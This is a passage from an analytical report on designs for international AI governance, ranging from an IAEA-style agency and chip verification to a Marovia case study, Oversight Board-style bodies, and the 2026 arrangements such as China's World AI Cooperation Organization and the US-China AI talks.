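| Weighted voting | Votes depend on something such as the size of the economy | Poorer states have little say over rules that affect them |
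| Permanent seats | Named states always sit on the board | The list goes out of date |
| Seats for the most advanced states | The board reserves places for whichever states lead in the technology at the time | States will dispute who leads |
| Consensus | Nothing passes if a member objects | Powerful states have more influence in practice, and decisions can stall |

The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the states that the outgoing board considers most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues like this model for AI because seats could move as countries' abilities changed, though they would also want technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers to have a voice. The model seems the most suitable option for a technology that changes so fast. It would also reward countries for reaching the frontier, although a board seat is a small incentive compared with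 the commercial and military benefits.

They leave the legal form open. A UN agency would have broad legitimacy but could suffer from rivalries among the Security Council's permanent members. The organisation could instead be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments and private bodies like Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Private bodies can often act faster, but governments may question their authority, as they have questioned ICANN's. That objection would be serious for a body whose decisions could cut a country off from its export markets.

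### Keeping developers' secrets

An inspector who examines a frontier model may learn how to build one. States are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and a model is even easier to steal, because someone can copy its files exactly.

In the 2023 design, national regulators would inspect developers in their own countries, such as the United States and China, and the IAIO would examine only how well those regulators did their jobs. International inspectors would therefore not need to see a leading developer's training methods.

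Setting standards could still reveal some secrets. Suppose an American developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO ought to lower its licensing threshold, but if American officials explained why, foreign competitors would learn that such a method existed. Trager and colleagues offer partial remedies. The officials could propose a lower threshold without giving the reason, or brief only the organisation's head and a few trusted staff, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Regulators could also estimate efficiency from a model's test results and training computation, without seeing the method.

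The paper acknowledges that these measures would not fully solve the problem. The firewall also keeps out auditors who need to see what is behind it. METR's review of Anthropic shows how much unpublished evidence can matter. If the IAIO has to rely on national regulators' accounts, it will have the most trouble when a regulator is protecting its country's leading developer.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes a technical way round this. In confidential computing, special hardware runs agreed code on private data and reveals only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The participants inspected one another's code, then ran it on data that none of them wanted to reveal. An auditor could use a similar arrangement to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions.

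Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For more sensitive systems, he suggests hardware that records a cryptographic commitment while a developer trains a model. A commitment is a kind of digital seal that reveals nothing about the data but shows later whether anyone has changed it. The developer would then bring the sealed data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The auditor's tests would run there, and only the results would leave.

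This substantially improves on the 2023 design because it could let foreign auditors check the evidence instead of trusting the regulator's summary. But the strongest version does not exist yet, and Harack expects a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### How a mid-sized state might fare

Marovia is a hypothetical country of 25 million people that exports $50 billion of goods and services a year to IAIO members. It has one promising AI developer, which accounts for $1 billion of those exports, and a data centre with 6,000 chips.

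Marovia wants to join so that its companies can keep selling abroad. Its existing law bans manipulative AI outright but has no system for approving a model on conditions, so parliament has to create one. The government cannot find enough specialists to run it and asks the IAIO to monitor companies instead. It must also ban AI products from uncertified states, including translation software from a neighbouring country that thousands of Marovian businesses use. Those businesses lose the software before anyone has gained from the certificate.

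The IAIO then has to judge a regulator with no record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has criteria that could help, including whether a country has carried out joint investigations with others or issued decisions about foreign AI providers since 2024. In its assessment of rules for AI agents, a country can reach the third of four tiers with policies alone, but needs regulatory action to go higher. The IAIO could use a similar scale to give Marovia a provisional certificate and upgrade it later.

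Two years later, the IAIO's monitors discover that the data centre has rented 3,000 chips to the developer for a month to train an unlicensed model. They report it to the government, which does nothing because it does not want to harm the country's best AI company. Marovia fails its next audit because, although its monitoring works, its enforcement does not.

Trager and colleagues do not say what should happen between a failed audit and the loss of a certificate. Suppose the IAIO follows the FATF's example and gives Marovia a year to correct the problem. If the government misses the deadline, the IAIO withdraws the certificate and the other members' trade restrictions take effect.

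The size of the penalty depends on how the import ban is worded. At one point Trager and colleagues describe a requirement that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified state. Marovian manufacturers could meet it by switching to an American model, so most of the loss would fall on the developer, which has $1 billion of foreign sales. Elsewhere they suggest admitting AI products only if every state in their supply chains is certified. That would exclude a medical scanner made in Marovia even if it ran on an American model. If such products earn $10 billion a year, the penalty is at least ten times as large as under the first wording.

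If protecting the developer is worth $2 billion a year to the government, only the broad ban would change its mind. The broad ban would also punish many companies that had done nothing wrong. Under either ban, Marovia could lose access to new chips but would keep its existing 6,000.

Losing the certificate could also make the developer harder to monitor. The IAIO monitors companies only at a state's request, so an angry government could end the inspections. To avoid this, the IAIO could require states that use the service to let inspections continue for a year or two after losing a certificate, though it would have little power to enforce this.

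### Rival powers and military AI

The IAIO would have most leverage over states like Marovia. Getting the United States and China to comply would be much harder. Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers agree less about AI than about nuclear weapons or aviation. Existing nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but each leading AI state might see inspections as a chance to learn about its rivals' developers.

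The proposal's answer is that these states share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them. It would also let a few aligned states begin alone, with stricter rules for themselves and a looser standard for everyone else. That might produce an organisation fairly quickly, but not necessarily one that includes both leading powers. Even close allies increasingly disagree. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, writes that the divide between American and European AI policy has "dramatically deepened", and that a binding agreement among the major powers is still out of sight.

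The IAIO would not cover military AI. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Elsewhere, they base the distinction on how people use the technology. A commercial model that an army buys would be civilian under the first definition but military under the second.

A government could exploit either definition. It could move a training run into its defence ministry, or declare that a commercial data centre was doing military work, and the IAIO would have no right to inspect it. Governments would be most tempted to do this with the most powerful models, where they have the most to gain from cutting back on safety.

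Trager and colleagues still have good reasons for starting with civilian AI. Arms control is slow, and companies were far ahead of governments. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested roughly $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to influence military systems, which use many of the same technologies and suppliers, and think a register of chips could later support an agreement on military AI.

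The exclusion seems acceptable while the most capable models come from private companies that sell them to the public. It would become a serious gap if governments took over frontier development. Harack suggests verification could let a state prove that its civilian computers were doing civilian work. That would help with computers the state had declared, but finding undeclared ones is a separate task.

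### Tracing AI through a supply chain

An import ban also requires customs officers to know which AI went into a product. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood. Its approved forests sell to approved traders, who sell to approved manufacturers, so the wood can be traced from the forest to the finished product. They suggest that digital marks could do something similar for AI.

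AI is harder to track than wood. If an engineer asks a chatbot to improve the design of a brake, nothing in the finished brake will show this. Some companies do not even know which models are in the software they buy, as the House committee found with Chinese open-weight models.

Small gaps in compliance would also add up. Suppose a car has parts from 200 suppliers, and each supplier has a 1 percent chance of having used uncertified AI. The chance that none of them has is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. A strict ban would exclude the other 87 percent of such cars, if anyone could detect the violations. If nobody could, the suppliers' signed declarations would mean little.

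Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say that export controls would have to evolve. A narrower ban would be more practical. It could cover AI services and products that run an AI model, but not goods merely designed with AI. Members could check those services and products more easily. They could also defend the ban more easily at the WTO, because bans based on how a product was made are harder to justify under trade law. But it would put less pressure on states like Marovia, whose manufacturers could continue much as before.

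### Who regulates first?

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states would regulate at home, probably through a mix of licences and legal liability. The IAIO would then align these existing systems. They also hoped that a global summit would set milestones and that states would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit. More than three years later, there is no IAIO, and the United States has no federal licensing system for frontier models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of these models but does not require them to hold a licence.

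Britain's experience has been similar. In late 2024, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-authored, argued that the law the British government was then preparing needed an international scope. In September 2026 the government was still "exploring" targeted action on national security risks and would not support a lawmaker's bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A government can refuse a ban and still license developers, but Britain clearly had not reached the stage that the 2023 proposal assumed.

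Even a willing government might need years to comply. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns that a new American agency could face this delay, and the agency would normally also have to publish its certification criteria for public comment before adopting them. American law has exceptions for military and foreign affairs and for emergencies, so a licensing agency might avoid some of the delay, but probably not for all of its rules.

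Trager's own advice has also changed somewhat. The 2023 report leaned towards a single national AI regulator. He later co-wrote *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a Tony Blair Institute report that recommended keeping Britain's sector-by-sector approach, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* describes. That report says only that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". The IAIO could certify a state with several regulators, but it would be harder to establish which of them was responsible for stopping a dangerous release.

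A deeper problem is that governments and the IAIO may each wait for the other to act first. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager co-directs, now warns that countries might refuse to regulate their companies unless they can see that their rivals are doing the same. Governments may therefore want international assurance before they create regulators, but the IAIO cannot certify regulators until they exist.

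Several of the 2023 authors have since worked on that assurance. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check that others are keeping it. Verification would help a government that wants to regulate but fears that its rivals will cheat, though not one that expects to win a race and doesn't want to slow down.

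*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (2024), which Trager co-wrote, looks for a smaller starting point. It accepts that international cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. The paper assesses nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to regulate, and whether systems need to work together. It finds a strong case for common rules on companies that provide computing power. Governments could start by making cloud companies report very large training runs, even before any government had built the full licensing system that the 2023 proposal assumed.

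## Other designs, from a body that binds companies to networks without a centre

The IAIO proposed in 2023 could reach developers only through the governments that regulate them, so it would have to wait for those governments to act, and they may be waiting for their rivals to act first. Rumman Chowdhury, then a fellow at Harvard, proposed a body that would give orders to AI companies directly. Others prefer an agency that governments join, and some want no central body.

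### A body that gives orders to companies

In *AI desperately needs global oversight*, Chowdhury (2023) argued that no single government, company or civil society group can deal with the disruption caused by generative AI. She wanted AI companies to fund a global governance body without conditions. The body would hear their advice but make its own binding decisions, and could require a developer to change a model or halt its use.

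None of the trade, aviation, shipping and finance bodies can do that to a company. ICAO cannot ground an airliner, for instance, and the FATF cannot close a bank.

Chowdhury drew partly on the IAEA and partly on the Oversight Board, a panel of about 20 experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. She told Marketplace (*Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, 2023) that "we don't need yet another global advisory body" and that she liked the board's ability to enforce its decisions. She also liked that its members earn enough to treat the work as a job, and that Meta pays into a trust, which then controls the money.

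*Artificial intelligence doesn't have to be inhumane* (Hendrickson and Chowdhury, 2023) goes beyond preventing harm and proposes a global body with the mission of "optimizing human flourishing". That mission might suit a research fund, but it is a poor test for deciding whether to stop a product. Experts can establish whether a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether a chatbot that writes people's letters helps them flourish. A developer that had to withdraw such a chatbot could fairly complain that it had broken no clear rule.

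### Authority without states

The Oversight Board's power comes from a promise by Meta. Facebook, as the company was then called, was condemned in 2018 over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its failure to deal with hate speech in Myanmar, according to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The company launched the board in response to such crises. It agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the board's recommendations on wider policy (Oversight Board, 2026).

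The board has used both powers often. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 policy recommendations. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports Meta's count of 326 recommendations answered by December 2025. By the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of them in whole or in part. That figure is weak evidence of how Meta treats the recommendations it most dislikes. When the board criticised Meta's rewritten hate speech policy, the company declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

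A binding decision usually requires Meta to act on only one post. An order to halt a leading AI model could cost its developer much of its revenue, so Meta's compliance is weak evidence that an AI company would comply with such an order.

The trust has not made the board financially secure either, because an irrevocable trust protects only the money a company has already paid into it. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. Meta then added enough money to the trust to fund the board through 2028, according to the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*.

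Having many funders would make the body less dependent on any one company's money. If ten companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose only a tenth of its income, but the company that left would no longer be bound by its orders.

Meta had also so far declined to move ahead with the board's plan to work for other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. The board has been trying to extend its influence anyway. In July 2026 it said that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). In October it published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026), but neither the statement nor the letter gives it any power over those developers.

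Chowdhury's body could get some legal force from contracts even without a government behind it. A developer might promise to obey the body's orders and put down a $500 million deposit that it would forfeit if it refused. But if the body ordered it to withdraw a model that earned $200 million a month in profit, three months of compliance would cost the developer more than losing the deposit.

The developer also has to sign. Companies that expect the strictest orders have the most reason to refuse, which leaves careful companies with costs that their competitors avoid. Large customers or insurers could insist on membership, but some developers would still stay outside the body, as some airlines stay outside IATA.

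Chowdhury told Marketplace that such a body should include governments as well as companies and civil society groups. Even with governments as members, each country with a developer would have to pass a statute or tell a regulator to enforce the body's orders to give them legal force. The body would therefore depend on willing governments, as the IAIO does.

Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the Oversight Board, accept that legislation is necessary but think it is too slow to work alone. They want AI companies to create independent bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms for members and published reasons for decisions. They think Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls short. The trust has appointed a majority of the company's board, but its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override its decisions.

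Yoshino and Lemos recommend the kind of institution they belong to, but their conditions are sensible. Such a body could be a useful extra check on companies that care about their reputations. It seems unlikely to stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model.

### Agencies that governments would join

The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues describe would set safety standards for advanced models, help national regulators apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Governments might run it alone or with companies and civil society. The proposal is similar to the IAIO but less definite, and its main contribution is a range of ways to attract reluctant members.

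One incentive to comply is money and technical help, which suits states that cannot afford a regulator. Ho and colleagues also point out that many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest, though the threat of grey-listing probably accounts for much of that interest.

Another reward for compliance could be access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues suggest a separate Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop models and share them with countries that the market serves badly. States could earn access by adopting stricter rules or restricting military AI. This might well attract a country with no developers of its own. But more powerful models would be riskier to share, because a model that can help engineers find and fix weaknesses in a hospital's software can also help someone attack the hospital.

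Access to computing power could also be a reward, but it loses value as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A state could therefore wait until it no longer needed the organisation's help, unless it wanted to stay at the frontier rather than only match today's models.

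Their last suggestion is to restrict AI imports from countries that the organisation has not certified. They compare this to states refusing flights from countries without ICAO certification. The comparison is slightly misleading, because ICAO audits states but does not certify them. An AI body that issued certificates would have more direct influence than ICAO and would anger more governments.

These rewards would offer little to a state that already has leading developers and plenty of chips. Ho and colleagues think broad agreement about the risks may help persuade such states, but expect some to fear secret cheating or the loss of state secrets. They add that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for biological weapons.

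*The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* (Marcus and Reuel, 2023) proposed a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, wanted governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics to support the agency, which would develop policies and technical tools together.

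They suggested that the agency could build tools to measure how much misinformation is online and how much of it comes from AI, which companies may have no commercial reason to do. It could also develop ways to check whether a chatbot is biased when an employer asks it to judge a job applicant, and give quick advice on new dangers, such as AI systems that control other AI systems.

Marcus and Reuel did not decide how much power the agency should have. They offered as models the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and ICAO, which they described as a softer body whose members make their own laws but take its advice. That description understates the pressure on a state that declares that its rules differ from ICAO's standards.

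To show support, they cited a poll in which 91 percent of 13,000 people across 11 countries agreed that AI needs careful management. Respondents could agree on that and still disagree about who should manage AI. The agency's subjects also ranged from hiring to autonomous software, which leaves it open to Nabil's objection to any single agency with so broad a mandate.

In a 2019 submission to a UN panel, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a more modest body, a Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law, which would coordinate existing efforts and encourage new treaties on neglected problems. For example, if ICAO and the IMO defined an autonomous system differently, the coordinator could spot the conflict before manufacturers had to design for both definitions.

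Governments would find such a body easy to accept because it takes no power from them, but that also makes it weak. The UN Environment Programme has a similar weakness, because the bodies that run environmental treaties do not have to defer to it when their work overlaps. Those bodies have fought over jurisdiction and even adopted contradictory policies.

### An agency that also inspects

Haydn Belfield, one of Kemp's co-authors in 2019, later designed a much stronger agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise national safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. He took this combination from the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects nuclear energy.

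The IAIO would mainly assess governments, while this agency would also monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself. Belfield calls the difference a matter of degree.

The agency could do much of the checking remotely by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would show only whether a chip was in use, not what it was computing.

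Random checks of this kind can be very effective. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, an auditor who tests 100 at random has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of missing them all. If it secretly uses 100, the chance rises to about 36 percent, but a run that small is much less likely to matter. The method works only on chips the agency knows about.

To make states join, Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a registry, and auditors would randomly check that chips were still at their registered locations.

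He argues that the supply chain makes this practical. Each good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He also points to the supply chain to answer critics who say that nuclear inspection is a poor model for software. Although a finished model is only a file, training one at the frontier takes a great deal of expensive equipment and electricity.

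Belfield's answer is strong for training but, like other controls on chips, does little about a model whose weights are already public. He also acknowledges that his scheme would be much less attractive if developers found methods that needed less computation, or if they could spread training over many sites.

The politics are difficult too. The scheme would build on national regulation, including an American executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The main reward, access to chips, would give little leverage over the United States or China. Belfield himself expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

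### The costs of a single centre

The year after they helped propose a coordinator, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined whether AI needed a central body at all, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They looked at how centralisation had worked in trade, climate and other fields, and found both advantages and disadvantages.

A central body can have great political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Environmental policy has no comparable centre, and its treaties have sometimes conflicted. The Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to resolve the conflict.

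Centralisation also saves effort. A ministry with two AI specialists can follow one organisation properly but not ten, and ten organisations would compete for the same scarce experts. Cihon and colleagues think scattered meetings could exclude many civil society groups altogether.

Large organisations, however, are slow to create and change. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to cut tariffs by 38 percent. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because the later round also produced rules on services and patents and created the WTO. But leading AI states have much more at stake than others and know more about the technology, and both differences tend to prolong negotiations.

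Companies can also concentrate their lobbying on a central body. If that body fails, the whole effort can fail too, or the body can block a better replacement. Having many bodies is only a partial defence, since a rich company or state can send representatives to all of them while a poor one cannot.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strict rules for a few states and mild rules for many. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway. A central AI body would probably face the same trade-off. Separate agreements could let a major power accept some obligations even if it rejected a complete package.

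They concluded that much depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than having none. For now, they advised researchers to watch whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps on their own. That was reasonable advice in 2020, but it becomes less attractive as models improve, because nobody has said how large a gap must be, or how long it must last, before governments stop watching and create a new body.

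### Several institutions at once

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects governments to end up with several overlapping institutions whatever they plan. Its 2024 paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, calls this arrangement a "regime complex", in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, with separate bodies for science, treaties and funding.

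The paper argues that this approach suits AI because governments need to make progress on very different problems at once. Almost every country could belong to a body that shares the benefits of AI, while a few with the right skills and common aims could move faster on security. Governments could also start with declarations and voluntary rules instead of waiting for a treaty.

Huw Roberts and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Global AI governance* (2024). They argued that rivalry between states and the weaknesses of existing international institutions make an ambitious new body unrealistic. They proposed strengthening the institutions that already work on AI and improving coordination among them. This could produce results sooner than a new treaty. But giving more staff to organisations that can only make recommendations would not make states follow advice they benefit from ignoring.

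Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) goes further and takes the internet as a model. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* responds to a call by more than 30 countries for tighter control of frontier AI, including a possible new international institution. Komaitis supports mandatory testing before release but doubts that one institution should oversee it.

No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the number resources that networks use, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Security also developed without a global authority. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States, but companies, universities and governments formed their own response teams. From 1990, a forum called FIRST helped these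 teams share information across borders.

Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to work in much the same way. Each country or region would develop expertise in how people there use AI. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a risk in a local language that one in Silicon Valley would miss. Common methods would let institutes elsewhere compare and reproduce the results, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle frontier models.

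This way of producing evidence would make governments less dependent on companies for information about the companies' products. Several independent tests could also catch errors that might otherwise spread from one regulator to others, as happened when other countries accepted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX.

This design is less convincing as a way to make companies act on the evidence. Internet standards need little outside enforcement because a network operator that ignores them soon cannot exchange data with anyone else, whereas an AI developer that ignores a safety test still has a model that works. The Nairobi institute could not make an American company open its model for testing, let alone withdraw it, unless the American government passed a law or Kenya's market was valuable enough to the company.

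Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he leaves rules and accountability to governments. His network therefore still needs governments to solve the problem a central body would try to solve.

### Gaps and the mildest forum

Supporters of a central body can also reply that a looser arrangement leaves gaps. If one institution covered civilian models and another covered weapons, neither might be responsible for a commercial model that an army adapts. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that regime complexes can produce gaps, duplication and incoherence, and considers the governance of cyberspace a warning.

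States can also choose whichever institution demands the least of them, a practice known as forum shopping. For example, a government with a leading developer might have three options. One forum requires independent tests that would cost the developer $300 million in delays, another requires a safety report that costs $20 million, and a third publishes principles that cost nothing. The government can join the third and tell its voters that it is cooperating internationally. Governments in the strictest forum then come under pressure to weaken their rules.

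Forum shopping sometimes helps. When talks on landmines stalled, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved to a new forum and produced the Ottawa Treaty. But Cihon and colleagues note that success usually depends on power, and the United States led most of the successful moves. In the 1980s and 1990s, for instance, rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body that developing countries preferred, eventually to the WTO.

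A central agency could also pay for expertise that a network might leave to rich countries. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that such an agency would give national testing efforts a global home, and that committed states, scientists and responsible companies could start it without waiting for everyone to agree. This answers the objection about slowness, but the founders would still need a way to influence those who did not join.

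The most promising arrangement would probably combine many institutes that test models and share warnings with a single body that sets the minimum standard and decides which governments meet it. The FATF and its regional bodies already work somewhat like this. States could still join less demanding forums, but membership would not get them chips or market access if suppliers and importers recognised only the common standard.

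The designs differ most in who can punish and in what they offer a state that would rather stay out.

| Design | Who is bound | Who checks | Who punishes | Why a reluctant state would join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI governance body | AI companies | The body itself | The body, by ordering changes or a halt | Little reason, though its orders need state backing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | States that adopt its standards | Possibly the organisation | Member states, through limits on imports or computing | Money, training, and access to AI and computing |
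| International Agency for AI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Shared tools and advice |
| Coordinator and Catalyser | Parties to any treaties it promotes | Whoever each treaty names | Depends on the treaty | It gives up almost nothing |
| International AI Agency | States, and through them developers and data centres | The agency, remotely or on site | States that export chips | Access to chips and a share of AI's benefits |
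| Overlapping institutions | Members of each institution | Each institution, on its own subject | Varies | It can choose the parts that suit it |
| Internet-style network | Companies, where national law requires tests | National and regional institutes | National governments | Expertise and shared warnings at low cost |

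## Which states would join an AI body, and on what terms

In the second half of 2026, governments signed or endorsed several AI arrangements. These are a better guide to what governments would accept than researchers' designs are. China founded an organisation, and Finland and Norway called for one. The United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, nine governments signed a declaration in Paris alongside nine companies, and a UN forum met for the first time. None of these arrangements penalises a state that ignores common rules.

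| Arrangement | Who is in it | Standards | Checks | Help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China, Russia and at least 35 other signatories | Coordinates rules and technical standards | None listed | Training, open-source projects, matching suppliers with users |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, later more than 30 countries | A new institution might set them | It might also enable verification | Wider access to testing expertise |
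| US-China talks | The two governments | None | None, but a channel for incidents | None |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | A common framework for testing models | Independent evaluation, with some results published | Easier access to testing methods |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members can attend the Dialogue | None | None | Discussion and an annual scientific report |

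### China and the organisation it founded

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization. The countries included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

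According to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, Article 3 of the agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it two of the four jobs of policy coordination. It is to align members' governance rules and technical standards, and to help members through training, open-source projects and a platform that matches suppliers of AI with countries that need it. Its listed functions do not include audits or penalties.

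The organisation's Council decides by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided that two thirds of all members attend. If all 37 signatories ratified, 25 would have to attend, and 17 of those 25 could pass a decision. China has no formal veto. Its influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and paying for projects, because the organisation can accept money from governments, companies and individuals on top of its members' dues.

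Joining commits a state to very little. A member does not have to open its regulator to auditors and can leave with a year's notice. These terms probably help explain why 37 countries signed within about two weeks, and they make the signatures weak evidence that those countries would accept audits like ICAO's. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the organisation could start work long before most signatories have ratified it.

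The United States and the EU's member states did not join. Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments were interested enough to attend but did not sign. Magliveras explains the EU's absence by its existing AI law, and thinks the founders were mainly seeking members in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The first explanation seems incomplete, since nothing he describes would require the EU to change its law. Western governments probably also had little interest in strengthening an organisation that China leads.

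The organisation offers China allies in UN debates, a say over technical standards and probably customers for its open-weight models. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also wants other countries to stop restricting its access to technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, criticises export controls as a zero-sum approach that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

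A duty to test models might be easier for China to accept than for the United States. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many generative AI providers to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Foreign auditors would be much harder for China to accept, because they might learn about Chinese developers' methods and chip supplies. The main obstacle to China joining is therefore that outside checks, more than shared standards, would conflict with its interests.

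The obvious side payment to China would be advanced chips in return for verified testing. But days before Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States acted to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to such chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Offering chips would also shrink the United States' lead, so it would probably do so only if it feared an AI disaster more than Chinese competition.

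### What the United States will and won't discuss

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global AI rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States and one other country voted against appointing the members of a new scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

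Trump repeated the message to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu reported the phrase as "globalist regulation", in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). If he opposes only globalist regulation, he could still license developers at home, and an AI body could then certify the American regulator. Under either version, he would not let an international body write the rules.

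Trump has nevertheless been willing to talk to China. In May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, the first of Trump's presidency. After a three-day summit in Washington that September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

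In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

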